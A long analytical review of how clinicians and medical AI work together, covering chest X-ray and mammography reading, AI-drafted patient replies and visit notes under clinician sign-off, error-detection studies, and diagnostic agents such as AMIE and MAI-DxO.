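Despite the MASAI results, an experiment on chest X-rays gives reason to doubt that radiologists always do better with a good AI beside them. *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) describes the experiment, which involved 227 professional radiologists and 324 past X-rays. The radiologists estimated how likely each patient was to have various conditions under four arrangements: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's estimates added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reanalyses the part of the experiment in which 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each arrangement.

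The AI ranked patients by risk better than 78% of the radiologists did, and its estimates were closer to the truth than those of 90% of them, according to Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026), in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. Most of the radiologists could therefore have improved by copying the AI's estimates, but on average they were no more accurate with them than without them.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to automation neglect, which means giving the AI's evidence too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then provides independent evidence that should multiply those odds by six, giving 6 to 4, or a 60% chance. If she gives that evidence half its proper weight, she multiplies her odds by the square root of six, about 2.4, and arrives at 38%. Her estimate has risen, but if she reports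 pneumonia only when she thinks it more likely than not, her report is the same as it would have been without the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists mistakenly treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own. The radiologist and the AI look at the same image and may both be reacting to the same shadow. In that case the AI's opinion adds less than it seems to, and she should not multiply by the full six. Ignoring this overlap leads radiologists to give the AI too much weight, while their other mistake leads them to give it too little, so telling them to trust the AI more would not fix the problem.

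It could also make things worse when the AI is wrong. Sánchez cites reading experiments, including one on mammograms, in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave incorrect suggestions or missed a cancer. The same radiologist can follow a wrong mark on one scan and discount a correct one on the next. She needs a way to tell correct marks from wrong ones, and a score alone may not be enough.

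Differences in the tasks and the software may fully explain why AI support worked in MASAI. But for most readings, the MASAI radiologists did not have to weigh the AI's opinion against their own, because they saw no marks on scans with scores from 1 to 7. The AI influenced the result largely by sending a second reader to the riskiest scans.

The chest X-ray result is consistent with a reliability analysis of 52 clinical studies, cited by Strong and colleagues. The analysis found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity, where human and AI together do better than either alone, is uncommon. The results varied with how the clinician and the AI worked together and with the clinician's expertise. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 76 of 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI reported positive results, but a study must also test the AI alone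 to show complementarity, because the AI might have done better by itself.

Sánchez gives the example of a test of diagnostic reasoning on which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to complementarity. Two radiologists found 4.50 cancers per 1,000 women, the AI alone found 4.43, and one radiologist plus the AI found 4.70. The margin is small, and the AI alone recalled far fewer women (1.55%, against 2.80% for the radiologist plus the AI). Still, the workflow may have helped, because the radiologists read without seeing the AI's result. They could neither ignore nor follow it at that stage, and only the consensus meeting had to weigh the two opinions.

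### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists' mistakes in weighing the AI's advice can be corrected, it is best to assign each case either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. The AI would take the cases where its estimate is reliable enough, and the radiologist would read the others without seeing its answer.

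*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* treats the same data as a choice among three options for each X-ray: the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI's assessment. Either option that involves a radiologist carries an extra cost, *c*, for her time. The best option is the one with the lowest total:

expected cost of errors + *c* if a radiologist takes part

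When *c* is zero, a radiologist should read any case where she is even slightly better than the AI. As *c* rises, more cases go to the AI, including some where the radiologist would be a little more accurate. A programme short of radiologists has a high *c*, which is the economic argument for letting the AI clear low-risk mammograms.

In the fullest version of this idea in breast screening, the AI clears scans it confidently classifies as normal, recalls women whose scans it confidently classifies as abnormal, and leaves the rest to radiologists. Sossavi and colleagues cite a simulation on nearly 1.9 million examinations from Britain, Germany and Sweden in which this arrangement found 8.3% more cancers and reduced the workload by 84%. Those figures should be treated with caution because they are much better than any from a live trial, and nobody in the simulation had to act on the AI's decisions.

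Rajpurkar, who worked on the chest X-ray experiment, has proposed a less drastic option, which is to show the AI's answer only when the AI is confident and the clinician is not. Ramesh and colleagues report that error fell by 10 percentage points in such cases. A clinician still reads every case, so this saves less time than dividing the cases would.

One objection to dividing the cases is that it depends on the AI's confidence meaning the same thing in every clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's software in England, reported good results on 115,973 past mammograms. In a silent evaluation at 12 working sites, the scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. If the AI had been clearing scans there with the old threshold, it could have cleared too many or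 too few.

The AI may also lack information that a radiologist has. All 14 cancers that the Copenhagen radiologists found among low-risk scans were new or had changed since the woman's previous examination. The radiologists could compare the images, but the AI did not have the earlier ones. In the Norwegian study, the AI was not significantly better overall when it had access to previous scans. Giving the AI earlier scans is still worth testing, because an overall measure could hide an improvement on a few cancers like these.

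Radiologists might also lose skill if they no longer read the easy cases. The evidence for this comes from colonoscopy. In a study that Sánchez cites, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Because the study only compared the two periods, something else may have caused the fall. Those doctors had also been using AI as they examined patients, whereas dividing the cases would leave radiologists to read the difficult scans unaided. That might keep them in practice.

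The argument for dividing cases between AI and radiologists is weaker if radiologists' mistakes in weighing the AI's advice can be corrected. Agarwal and colleagues attached this condition to their conclusion, which is based on radiologists reading past X-rays, where a mistake could not hurt a patient. Better training or a better display might make the assisted radiologist the best choice for more cases. But a programme would need to show this with its own readers, since an accurate AI does not guarantee it.

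The hardest objection to answer is that the AI's misses would be difficult to detect if radiologists stopped reading low-risk scans. Copenhagen knows about its 14 cancers because a radiologist still reads every one of these scans. Without those readings, a programme would learn of misses only when women developed symptoms or came back for their next screening. Radiologists could read a random sample of cleared scans, but at Copenhagen's rate they could find only two or three cancers in a sample of 10,000, too few to tell whether the AI had become somewhat worse.

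## Patient messages and visit notes drafted by AI and approved by clinicians

AI software drafts a reply to a patient or a note about a visit, and a clinician approves every draft ("AI acts, human confirms"). This differs from screening programmes that let AI clear scans without a person. How safe this is depends on how many faulty drafts the clinician corrects, which researchers have studied much less than the time the drafts save.

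### From a patient's question to a reply

Nearly 90% of American health systems have a patient portal, a secure website or app through which patients write to their clinic. Message volume rose by 157% with the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high, according to Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. Clinicians often answer after hours, which is why health systems want help with the drafting. It works like this:

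1. The patient sends a message, for example to ask whether a new cough could come from her tablets.
2. The software passes the message to a language model, along with material from her record, such as the last visit note and earlier messages.
3. The draft appears below her message in the clinician's inbox.
4. The clinician edits the draft, or ignores it and writes her own reply.
5. She sends the reply, which is the sign-off.

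Clinicians do not use most of the drafts. Among the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, staff at one health system used 12% of 21,323 drafts, and staff at another used 20%. At a third, the share rose from 17.5% to 35.8% after nurses joined the physicians, but only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. All three health systems used GPT-4, so newer models may do better.

Clinicians spend time reading drafts even when they don't use them. In a study of 10,679 replies, physicians who had drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply, and sent longer messages. In another study, drafts saved no time, but clinicians reported a lighter task load and less exhaustion.

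More recent work suggests that editing AI drafts is still a burden. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which compared AI replies with what physicians would write. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The analysis estimated how much editing the drafts would need, but did not time clinicians at work.

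More than 100 health systems use generative AI for clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) assembled 146,681 sets of a patient's message, an AI draft and the clinician's reply from three months of messages at Stanford Health Care alone, beginning in October 2024. But clinicians ignore so many drafts that the number produced is a poor measure of how many patients receive AI-written text.

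### From a recorded visit to a signed note

AI note-taking tools are usually called ambient scribes. With older dictation software, the clinician speaks the note aloud and the program types it. An ambient scribe listens to the conversation with the patient and works out what belongs in the note. It can therefore omit a detail, attribute it to the wrong person or invent one, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out. The steps are:

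1. The clinician asks the patient's permission and starts recording, often on a phone.
2. The software turns the speech into text, and a language model writes a draft in sections: the history of the illness, the examination, the results, and the assessment and plan.
3. The draft arrives soon after the visit. In one comparison of products, it took about a minute for a 15-minute visit.
4. The clinician chooses which sections to insert into the record and edits them. In a simulation, this took 4.5 minutes per note on average.
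5. She signs the note, and other clinicians then rely on it as the account of what happened.

Both timings come from *For the record*, a review of these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare. Clinicians checking notes have one advantage over those checking replies, because they were at the visit and can compare the draft with what they remember. The advantage shrinks if they read the draft at the end of the day, after twenty other patients.

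Use of AI scribes varies a good deal between health systems. At UW Health in Wisconsin, 556 clinicians have a scribe and use it for 64.2% of eligible notes (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). A study of five American institutions included 1,809 clinicians who had adopted scribes. Of the 1,357 whose level of use was known, 780 used the scribe for less than half of their notes (The Medical Republic, *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*). There seems to be no reliable national count of AI-drafted notes or messages.

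### Time saved

Two randomised trials from 2025 measured the time clinicians spend on notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or their usual way of working. Compared with the usual way, time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). It fell by 1.7% with DAX, which could easily be chance. The confidence intervals for the two products overlap widely, so the trial doesn't show that Nabla is better.

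Physicians in that trial used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If the tools saved time only in those visits, the time saved per drafted note was greater than the overall average.

In the Wisconsin trial, 66 clinicians began using an AI scribe made by Abridge at one of three randomly assigned times. They spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day on notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Afshar and Baumann found that this saving held up when they removed extreme values, but a saving of half an hour a day in work outside normal hours did not.

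The five-institution study was not randomised, but it was much larger, with 8,581 clinicians. Those who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patients. The reduction was far larger in the simulated visits of *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, where a scribe cut documentation by 69%, from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%. In practice, clinicians don't use the tool at every visit, as they do in a simulation.

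Clinicians seem to value AI scribes for more than the time they save. In the Wisconsin trial, work exhaustion fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Rebecca Mishuris, who co-authored the five-institution study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time saved is unlikely to explain all of the change in burnout. Clinicians may find it a relief to type less while the patient is talking, even if their working day is no shorter.

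### Errors in the drafts, and what clinicians change

Physicians using DAX or Nabla said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" (an average of 2.7 or 2.8 on a five-point scale), and their trial recorded one mild adverse event. In the Wisconsin trial, a language model gave 7,966 notes an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, but some of those notes could still contain serious mistakes. Neither trial counted errors by comparing notes with recordings of the visits.

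Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, compared notes with transcripts. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and collected 565 notes, which no clinician had edited. They used language models to search the notes for possible errors, then used two models from different companies to try to refute each one. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes.

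The errors were concentrated in information about allergies and medication, in invented patient identities, and in telephone consultations, where two of the products recorded what patients said as physical examinations. In one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note still described one.

Clinicians who checked samples of these errors, without knowing which candidates the models had upheld, agreed with 32 of 33. However, the count depends heavily on how strict the checkers are, so a scribe's error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the standard used. When Fox and colleagues gave one of the models a more lenient standard, the share of candidates it accepted rose from 9% to 79%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard.

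Notes written by people have errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. They also cite an independent study in which 30 raters compared notes from 11 AI products with notes by 18 people and scored the AI notes lower on every measure of quality. These studies suggest that unedited AI notes are somewhat worse than human ones, though the gap is much smaller than an error rate of one AI note in three might imply.

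Clinicians make many corrections to AI-drafted notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with the final text in 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine, and found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, about nine per note. Most concerned clinical facts. Of the edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication. For example, one clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg.

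Guo and colleagues included only notes that clinicians had edited, so their figures don't show how many drafts clinicians sign unchanged. A count of edits also can't show how many errors the clinicians missed. To measure that, researchers need to know in advance where the errors are.

### The planted-error simulation

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published an experiment that met this condition. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area and asked them to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

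- a misspelled drug name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted responses that contained four errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and on average a physician missed two thirds of them. Only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without edits.

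These figures also imply that at least 20% of the physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in, because at least 65% missed the error and at most 45% sent the draft unedited. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would count these replies as well checked.

Ninety percent of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. These physicians had a finished reply in front of them and only had to send it, unlike the physicians in Pakistan who received flawed diagnostic advice.

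The miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 20 physicians and four errors. The physicians may have been less careful because the patients were fictitious, or more careful because they knew researchers would examine their work. Even so, if physician review were generally reliable, only a very unusual sample would show physicians missing two-thirds of the errors.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on visit notes. The closest evidence is a scribe vendor's study of 385 consultations, which Fox and colleagues cite. An automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without help flagged them in 6.2%. If all the automated findings were real, the clinicians noticed about a quarter of the faulty notes. But the vendor deliberately used two checks of different sensitivity, so false alarms may explain some of the gap.

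### What approval adds

A simple formula shows how much a reviewer improves the drafts. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are faulty, *d* the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of sound drafts that she spoils, for example by deleting a warning or mistyping a dose. The share that is faulty after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Here *e*(1 − *d*) is the share with faults she missed, and (1 − *e*)*f* is the share with faults she introduced.

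Suppose 5% of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and the reviewer corrects 40% of the faulty drafts but introduces faults into 1% of the sound ones. She corrects 20 of the 50 faulty drafts, misses 30, and introduces faults into 9 or 10 of the 950 sound ones. About 40 faulty replies reach patients, compared with 50 without review.

The table shows the same calculation using the detection rate from the simulation, where physicians corrected about a third of the faulty drafts. The last row, for visit notes, assumes the same detection rate and uses the error rate that Fox and colleagues found.

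| Case | *e* | *d* | *f* | Faulty before review, per 1,000 | Faulty after review, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 5% | 40% | 1% | 50 | 40 |
| Detection rate from the simulation | 5% | 33% | 1% | 50 | 43 |
| Same reviewer, better drafts | 1% | 33% | 1% | 10 | 17 |
| Visit notes, if the same rate applies | 31.3% | 33% | 1% | 313 | 216 |

With better drafts, the reviewer does more harm than good, because she has only 10 faulty drafts to correct and 990 sound ones to spoil. Review reduces the number of faults only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the share of drafts that are faulty, *d* is the share of faulty drafts she corrects, and *f* is the share of sound drafts she spoils. If she spoils 1% of the sound drafts, she has to correct more than 19% of the faulty ones when 5% of drafts are faulty, and more than 99% when 1% are faulty.

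This result depends on *f*, and the 1% is a guess. If she spoils only one sound draft in 1,000, about 8 of the 1,000 better drafts are faulty after review instead of 17, and her check is again worth having. Arguing that clinicians should stop approving very good drafts would first require measuring how often they spoil them, which researchers have largely neglected to do.

The formula also treats all faults as equal. A reviewer who introduces ten typos but catches one overlooked blood clot has made the replies safer, even though more of them contain a fault. Severe faults may be uncommon, but in a study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts for hypothetical cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death.

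The formula covers only the drafts that clinicians use. Clinicians ignore most drafts, and may avoid many faulty ones this way, but only if they tend to reject drafts because they noticed something wrong. If they reject drafts mainly for their length or tone, faulty drafts may be just as common among those they use.

### Why better drafts may get weaker checks

In the table, the detection rate stays at a third when the drafts improve, but in practice it may fall. If the share of faulty drafts drops from 5% to 1%, a clinician who used to find something wrong in at most one draft in 20 may have to read a hundred before she finds anything. Careful reading takes as long as before but is less likely to find a fault, so a busy clinician has good reason to read faster.

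Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians in their simulation may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, physicians may scrutinize real drafts even less, because 4 of the 18 drafts in the simulation (22%) were faulty, compared with 5% in the illustration.

Results from dictation software fit this explanation. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, reviewers corrected nearly nine in ten of the faulty ones. With so many errors, they had good reason to read closely. But a misheard word in a dictated note often looks like nonsense, while a language model's mistakes tend to read smoothly, so the difference may be due to the kind of error as well as the number of errors.

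Sánchez describes a mammogram experiment designed to build radiologists' trust in suggestions presented as AI output. The suggestions were always right on the first 10 scans and wrong on 12 of the next 40. When a suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of the scans correctly, compared with 82.3% when it was right. Inexperienced radiologists dropped to 19.8%. Every radiologist had the same reliable start, so the experiment can't show how much that start contributed to the drop in accuracy.

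As models improve, the remaining errors may also become harder to catch. A better model makes fewer spelling mistakes and obvious blunders, which are the easiest to notice. Omissions are harder to notice because the reviewer has to think of something that is not on the page. In the simulation, only five of the 20 physicians caught the missed ketoacidosis.

A lower detection rate can cancel out a small improvement in the drafts. If a reviewer corrects 40% of 50 faulty drafts, she lets 30 through, not counting any good drafts she spoils. If better software reduces the 50 to 40 but she now corrects only 20%, she lets 32 through. A large improvement would still reduce the total. If the software produced only 25 faulty drafts, fewer than the original 30 would reach patients even if she stopped checking.

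A clinician may not know when a scribe's error rate has changed. Afshar and Baumann note that vendors can update a scribe without warning, so the product in week 15 may not behave as it did in week 2. UW Health therefore monitors how clinicians use the scribe and how long they spend on notes, and investigates sudden shifts. This could reveal a change in the scribe, but clinicians who had stopped reading carefully might sign worse drafts just as quickly.

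### Remedies for careless approval

Software can link each statement in a note to the part of the transcript it came from, or mark the passages with the lowest confidence scores. Both ideas are sensible, but no published trial seems to have tested whether either leads clinicians to correct more errors before they sign. Links make the statements in a note quicker to check, but they can't help with omissions, because omitted information has no statement in the note to link.

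Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies of explanations or signs of uncertainty, such as confidence scores and heatmaps over a scan. In 38, these features helped people understand the AI's output or diagnose more accurately. In 22, some formats added mental effort or made people rely on the AI too much. The traffic-light ratings tested by Qazi, Ali and colleagues improved physicians' scores, but the physicians were diagnosing written cases rather than approving drafts.

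Chen and colleagues tested software that checks draft replies to patient messages at Stanford for errors. For each draft, the software finds up to five similar past messages and the replies clinicians sent. A language model uses these to help determine whether the draft contains an error and, if so, which of 59 types. A physician reviewed 100 of the drafts to provide the reference answers.

| Result for specific error types | Without past replies | With past replies |
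|---|---|---|
| Share of the physician's errors that the check found | 29% | 58% |
| Share of the check's flags that were correct | 23% | 44% |

The past replies roughly doubled both figures. Still, the check missed 43 of the 102 errors the physician identified, and 75 of its 134 flags were false alarms. The study tested only the check and did not show the flags to clinicians.

Whether flags like these would help depends on what clinicians do with them. Suppose the check flags 58% of the faults. If clinicians correct 90% of the flagged faults and 10% of the rest, they correct 56% in all, well above the third corrected in the simulation. But if false alarms make them impatient and they correct only 40% of the flagged faults, the total falls to 27%, worse than with no flags. The second case is quite possible, since clinicians in Nairobi fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that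 reviewers examined.

Automated checks, like human reviewers, have difficulty catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the study by Fox and colleagues, calls this problem "omission blindness". One checking prompt it reproduces tells the model to examine each thing in the note that differs from the transcript and to flag invented facts, misrepresentations and conclusions that go too far. These instructions do not direct the model to report an allergy that the patient mentioned but the note left out. The same weakness may have raised the Wisconsin notes' average thoroughness score of 4.57 out of 5, which was also given by a language model.

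Clinicians could also focus their checks where errors are most likely. The results from Fox and colleagues suggest checking allergies and medication in every note, and any examination recorded after a telephone call. This takes less time than reading every line with equal care, but it hasn't been tested either, and a clinician who reads only those sections will miss errors elsewhere.

Connecting an AI scribe to a clinic's patient records can prevent some errors without relying on clinicians to catch them. The scribes that Fox and colleagues tested had no access to records, so they sometimes invented names and dates that a record would have supplied. Without those errors, the share of faulty notes falls from 31.3% to 24.8%.

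## Diagnostic agents that need a physician's sign-off

An AI scribe writes up a visit that a clinician has conducted, whereas a diagnostic agent interviews the patient itself, works out what may be wrong and drafts a plan for a physician to approve. Both are at the level "AI acts, human confirms", but the physician approving the agent's plan has more to check and can't check it against their own memory of the visit.

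Google has tested this arrangement with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system that runs on its Gemini language models and interviews patients by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called guardrailed AMIE, which must leave all advice to a physician.

### What the agent may not tell the patient

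The ban covers what Vedadi and colleagues call individualised medical advice. AMIE may not offer a diagnosis based on the patient's symptoms, history or test results, or recommend anything tailored to her, such as a drug, test, referral or change of habits. When an actor playing a patient asked if the problem could be cancer, AMIE replied that the worry was natural but that it couldn't give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

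Instructing the model not to give advice would not be reliable on its own, because worried patients press for an answer and a model trained to be helpful may give one. A second program therefore screens every reply before the patient sees it. If it detects advice, it rewrites the reply. It makes at most three attempts per turn so that the chat doesn't stall.

AMIE starts the interview by taking a general history. Once it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions to distinguish between them, without revealing the list. It then summarises what the patient has said, asks the patient to correct any mistakes, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

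For the physician, AMIE turns the transcript into a SOAP note, a standard format with four parts: the patient's own account (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and the plan. The physician sees both on one screen, next to the transcript. She can rewrite any part of the note or the message, but not the transcript. Then she either signs off on the message or asks the patient to come for a follow-up consultation.

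AMIE needs a physician's approval only for its advice. It takes the history on its own, choosing its questions without consulting anyone. A physician who notices that AMIE never asked about chest pain has to arrange a follow-up or decide without the answer.

With guardrailed AMIE, the physician can do her review hours after the interview, which makes staffing easier. At the telehealth company Alan, by contrast, a general practitioner must rate every reply from a chatbot called Mo within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues object that this limits the AI to as many patients as physicians have time to watch. K Health, a virtual clinic, works more like guardrailed AMIE. Its chatbot interviews the patient and proposes diagnoses and treatments, but a physician must review every prescription before it goes out.

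### The test with patient actors

Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. They went through each case three times by text chat: with AMIE, with a primary care physician who had only a few years' experience, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a physician's supervision). Like AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted each interview. A separate panel of 19 physicians then graded the results.

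| Result | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individualised advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Listed warning signs covered in the interview | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as graded by a language model | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Messages the reviewing physician accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
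| Cases rated favourably overall after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

In the six interviews where AMIE fell short, the graders saw possible but not definite advice. A typical example was a remark that a more detailed log of blood-pressure readings would be helpful.

The comparison puts the human interviewers at a disadvantage, because physicians normally tell patients what they think during a consultation and these had no training in withholding their views. One told a patient she would order blood tests that the reviewer had not yet approved. The study had no group of physicians holding ordinary consultations, so AMIE's lead shows that it does this unusual job well, but not that it is a better doctor. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work.

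Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. That figure is rough because the consultation times come from an earlier AMIE study. In the new study, physicians spent slightly longer reviewing AMIE's cases than those from human interviewers, probably because AMIE's notes were longer. In interviews afterwards, the physicians described reviewing as hard work.

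The graders considered the physician's final decision appropriate in only half of the AMIE cases. In another 43% they thought the physician had not edited the message properly, and in the remaining 7% they thought the physician had too little information. Since the reviewers signed off 56 of the 60 messages, they must have approved many that another physician would have changed. Some of the disagreement is ordinary between doctors, and the scores were even lower for cases from human interviewers.

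### AMIE with real patients in Boston

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version was not barred from giving advice, and at the end of the chat it gave patients possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician, who received the transcript and a summary.

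The clinician then saw the patient and made her own diagnosis and plan, so for her the level was "AI suggests, human acts". AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, but the researchers withheld these plans from patients and clinicians and used them only for comparison. The study therefore tested AMIE's interviewing and reasoning on real patients, but not sign-off.

A physician watched every chat live and could stop it, for instance if she saw a risk of harm or the patient became distressed. None of the 100 chats had to be stopped. The physician spoke to patients three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future. The lack of stops is encouraging, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also fairly low-risk, because clinic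 staff had already directed emergencies elsewhere and the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

Ninety-eight patients went on to their appointments. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's record. It was on AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities in 88 cases (90%), among the first three in 73, and at the top in 55 (56%). These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy, because no test confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, and the clinician may have read AMIE's list before diagnosing the patient.

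Without knowing whose work they were reading, physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians'. Their ratings of whether the plans were safe and appropriate didn't differ significantly, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they had met the patient and could read AMIE's interview, while AMIE had only the chat.

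In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians reported having had no chance to look at the transcript or summary AMIE sent them before the appointment. In Boston this did little harm, because the clinician saw the patient anyway. If a plan had needed their approval, these clinicians would have had to delay it or sign it unread.

### Agents that draft and queue in the health record

AMIE's work ends with a note and a message. Other agents, such as the L3 systems on the scale by Ye and colleagues, draft orders inside the electronic health record and queue them for sign-off. This "draft and queue" pattern depends on permissions that let the agent read the record and add to the queue, but let only a clinician release an order.

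In the queue, the clinician reviews only the agent's last step. Suppose the agent mistakes an old kidney test for the latest one and uses it to calculate a dose. The order would look normal, and the clinician would have to open the test results to find the mistake. Ye and colleagues therefore want evaluators to check how safely an agent uses its tools and whether it leaves an audit trail.

Linking agents together can also increase errors. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites research on medical systems made up of several agents. Agents that rarely invented information when tested separately did so at rates approaching 14% when linked, because one agent's error led the next to make things up. A hospital could therefore test each agent, find it sound, and still get a queue with many faulty orders.

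Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also interviewed 20 people in the United States who build, install, study or use healthcare AI. They found that agents sold as autonomous operate under near-total human oversight because of concerns about safety, regulation and liability. The interviewees did not agree on what "agentic" means. This vagueness makes it easier for vendors to overpromise and harder to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong.

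The study interviewed only twenty people, some of them recruited through other interviewees, so it can't establish how common any arrangement is. Few of the interviewees were practising clinicians. Their account is consistent with how researchers test agents. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an analysis in which 83% of evaluations of agents measured technical correctness, 30% measured human factors and only 5% measured behaviour over time. Most evaluations would therefore not detect that a clinician who read the queue carefully in the first month was hardly reading it by the sixth.

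### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

In results Microsoft published in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO was much better at diagnosis than physicians, which makes their sign-off harder to justify. MAI-DxO coordinates a simulated panel of experts. It decides what to ask the patient, which examinations and tests to order, and when it has enough evidence for a diagnosis, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

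Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system was right on 83% of very hard simulated cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it was right on 80%, against 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without references solved 22% of the 304 journal cases. The physicians were generalists working alone. A hospital would normally send such cases to specialists, whom Microsoft did not include, so the gap between the AI and a specialist reviewer may be smaller.

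In these comparisons, the AI and the physicians worked separately, and nobody reviewed the AI's answers. The table uses a simple calculation to roughly estimate what review would involve, assuming that the AI and the physician make mistakes independently of each other.

| Out of 100 cases | Hard journal cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 38 |
| AI right, physician wrong | 53 | 42 |
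| Physician right, AI wrong | 6 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 11 | 11 |

If the physician overruled the AI whenever they disagreed, she would correct its diagnosis in 6 of the journal cases and replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one in 53. Always deferring to the AI would leave its diagnoses unchanged, so to improve on it she has to recognise the few disagreements in which she is right. The AI gets 83 diagnoses right and 17 wrong, so by the formula for error after review, she must be about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to overturn a right one.

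The physician may do this better than her score of 36% suggests, because it is easier to recognise a good diagnosis than to think of it. A physician who would never have considered a rare disease can often see that it explains the test results. But the assumption that her mistakes are independent of the AI's is probably too optimistic. Cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be difficult for her as well, which would leave fewer than six that she could correct.

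### What reviewers' changes did to the diagnosis

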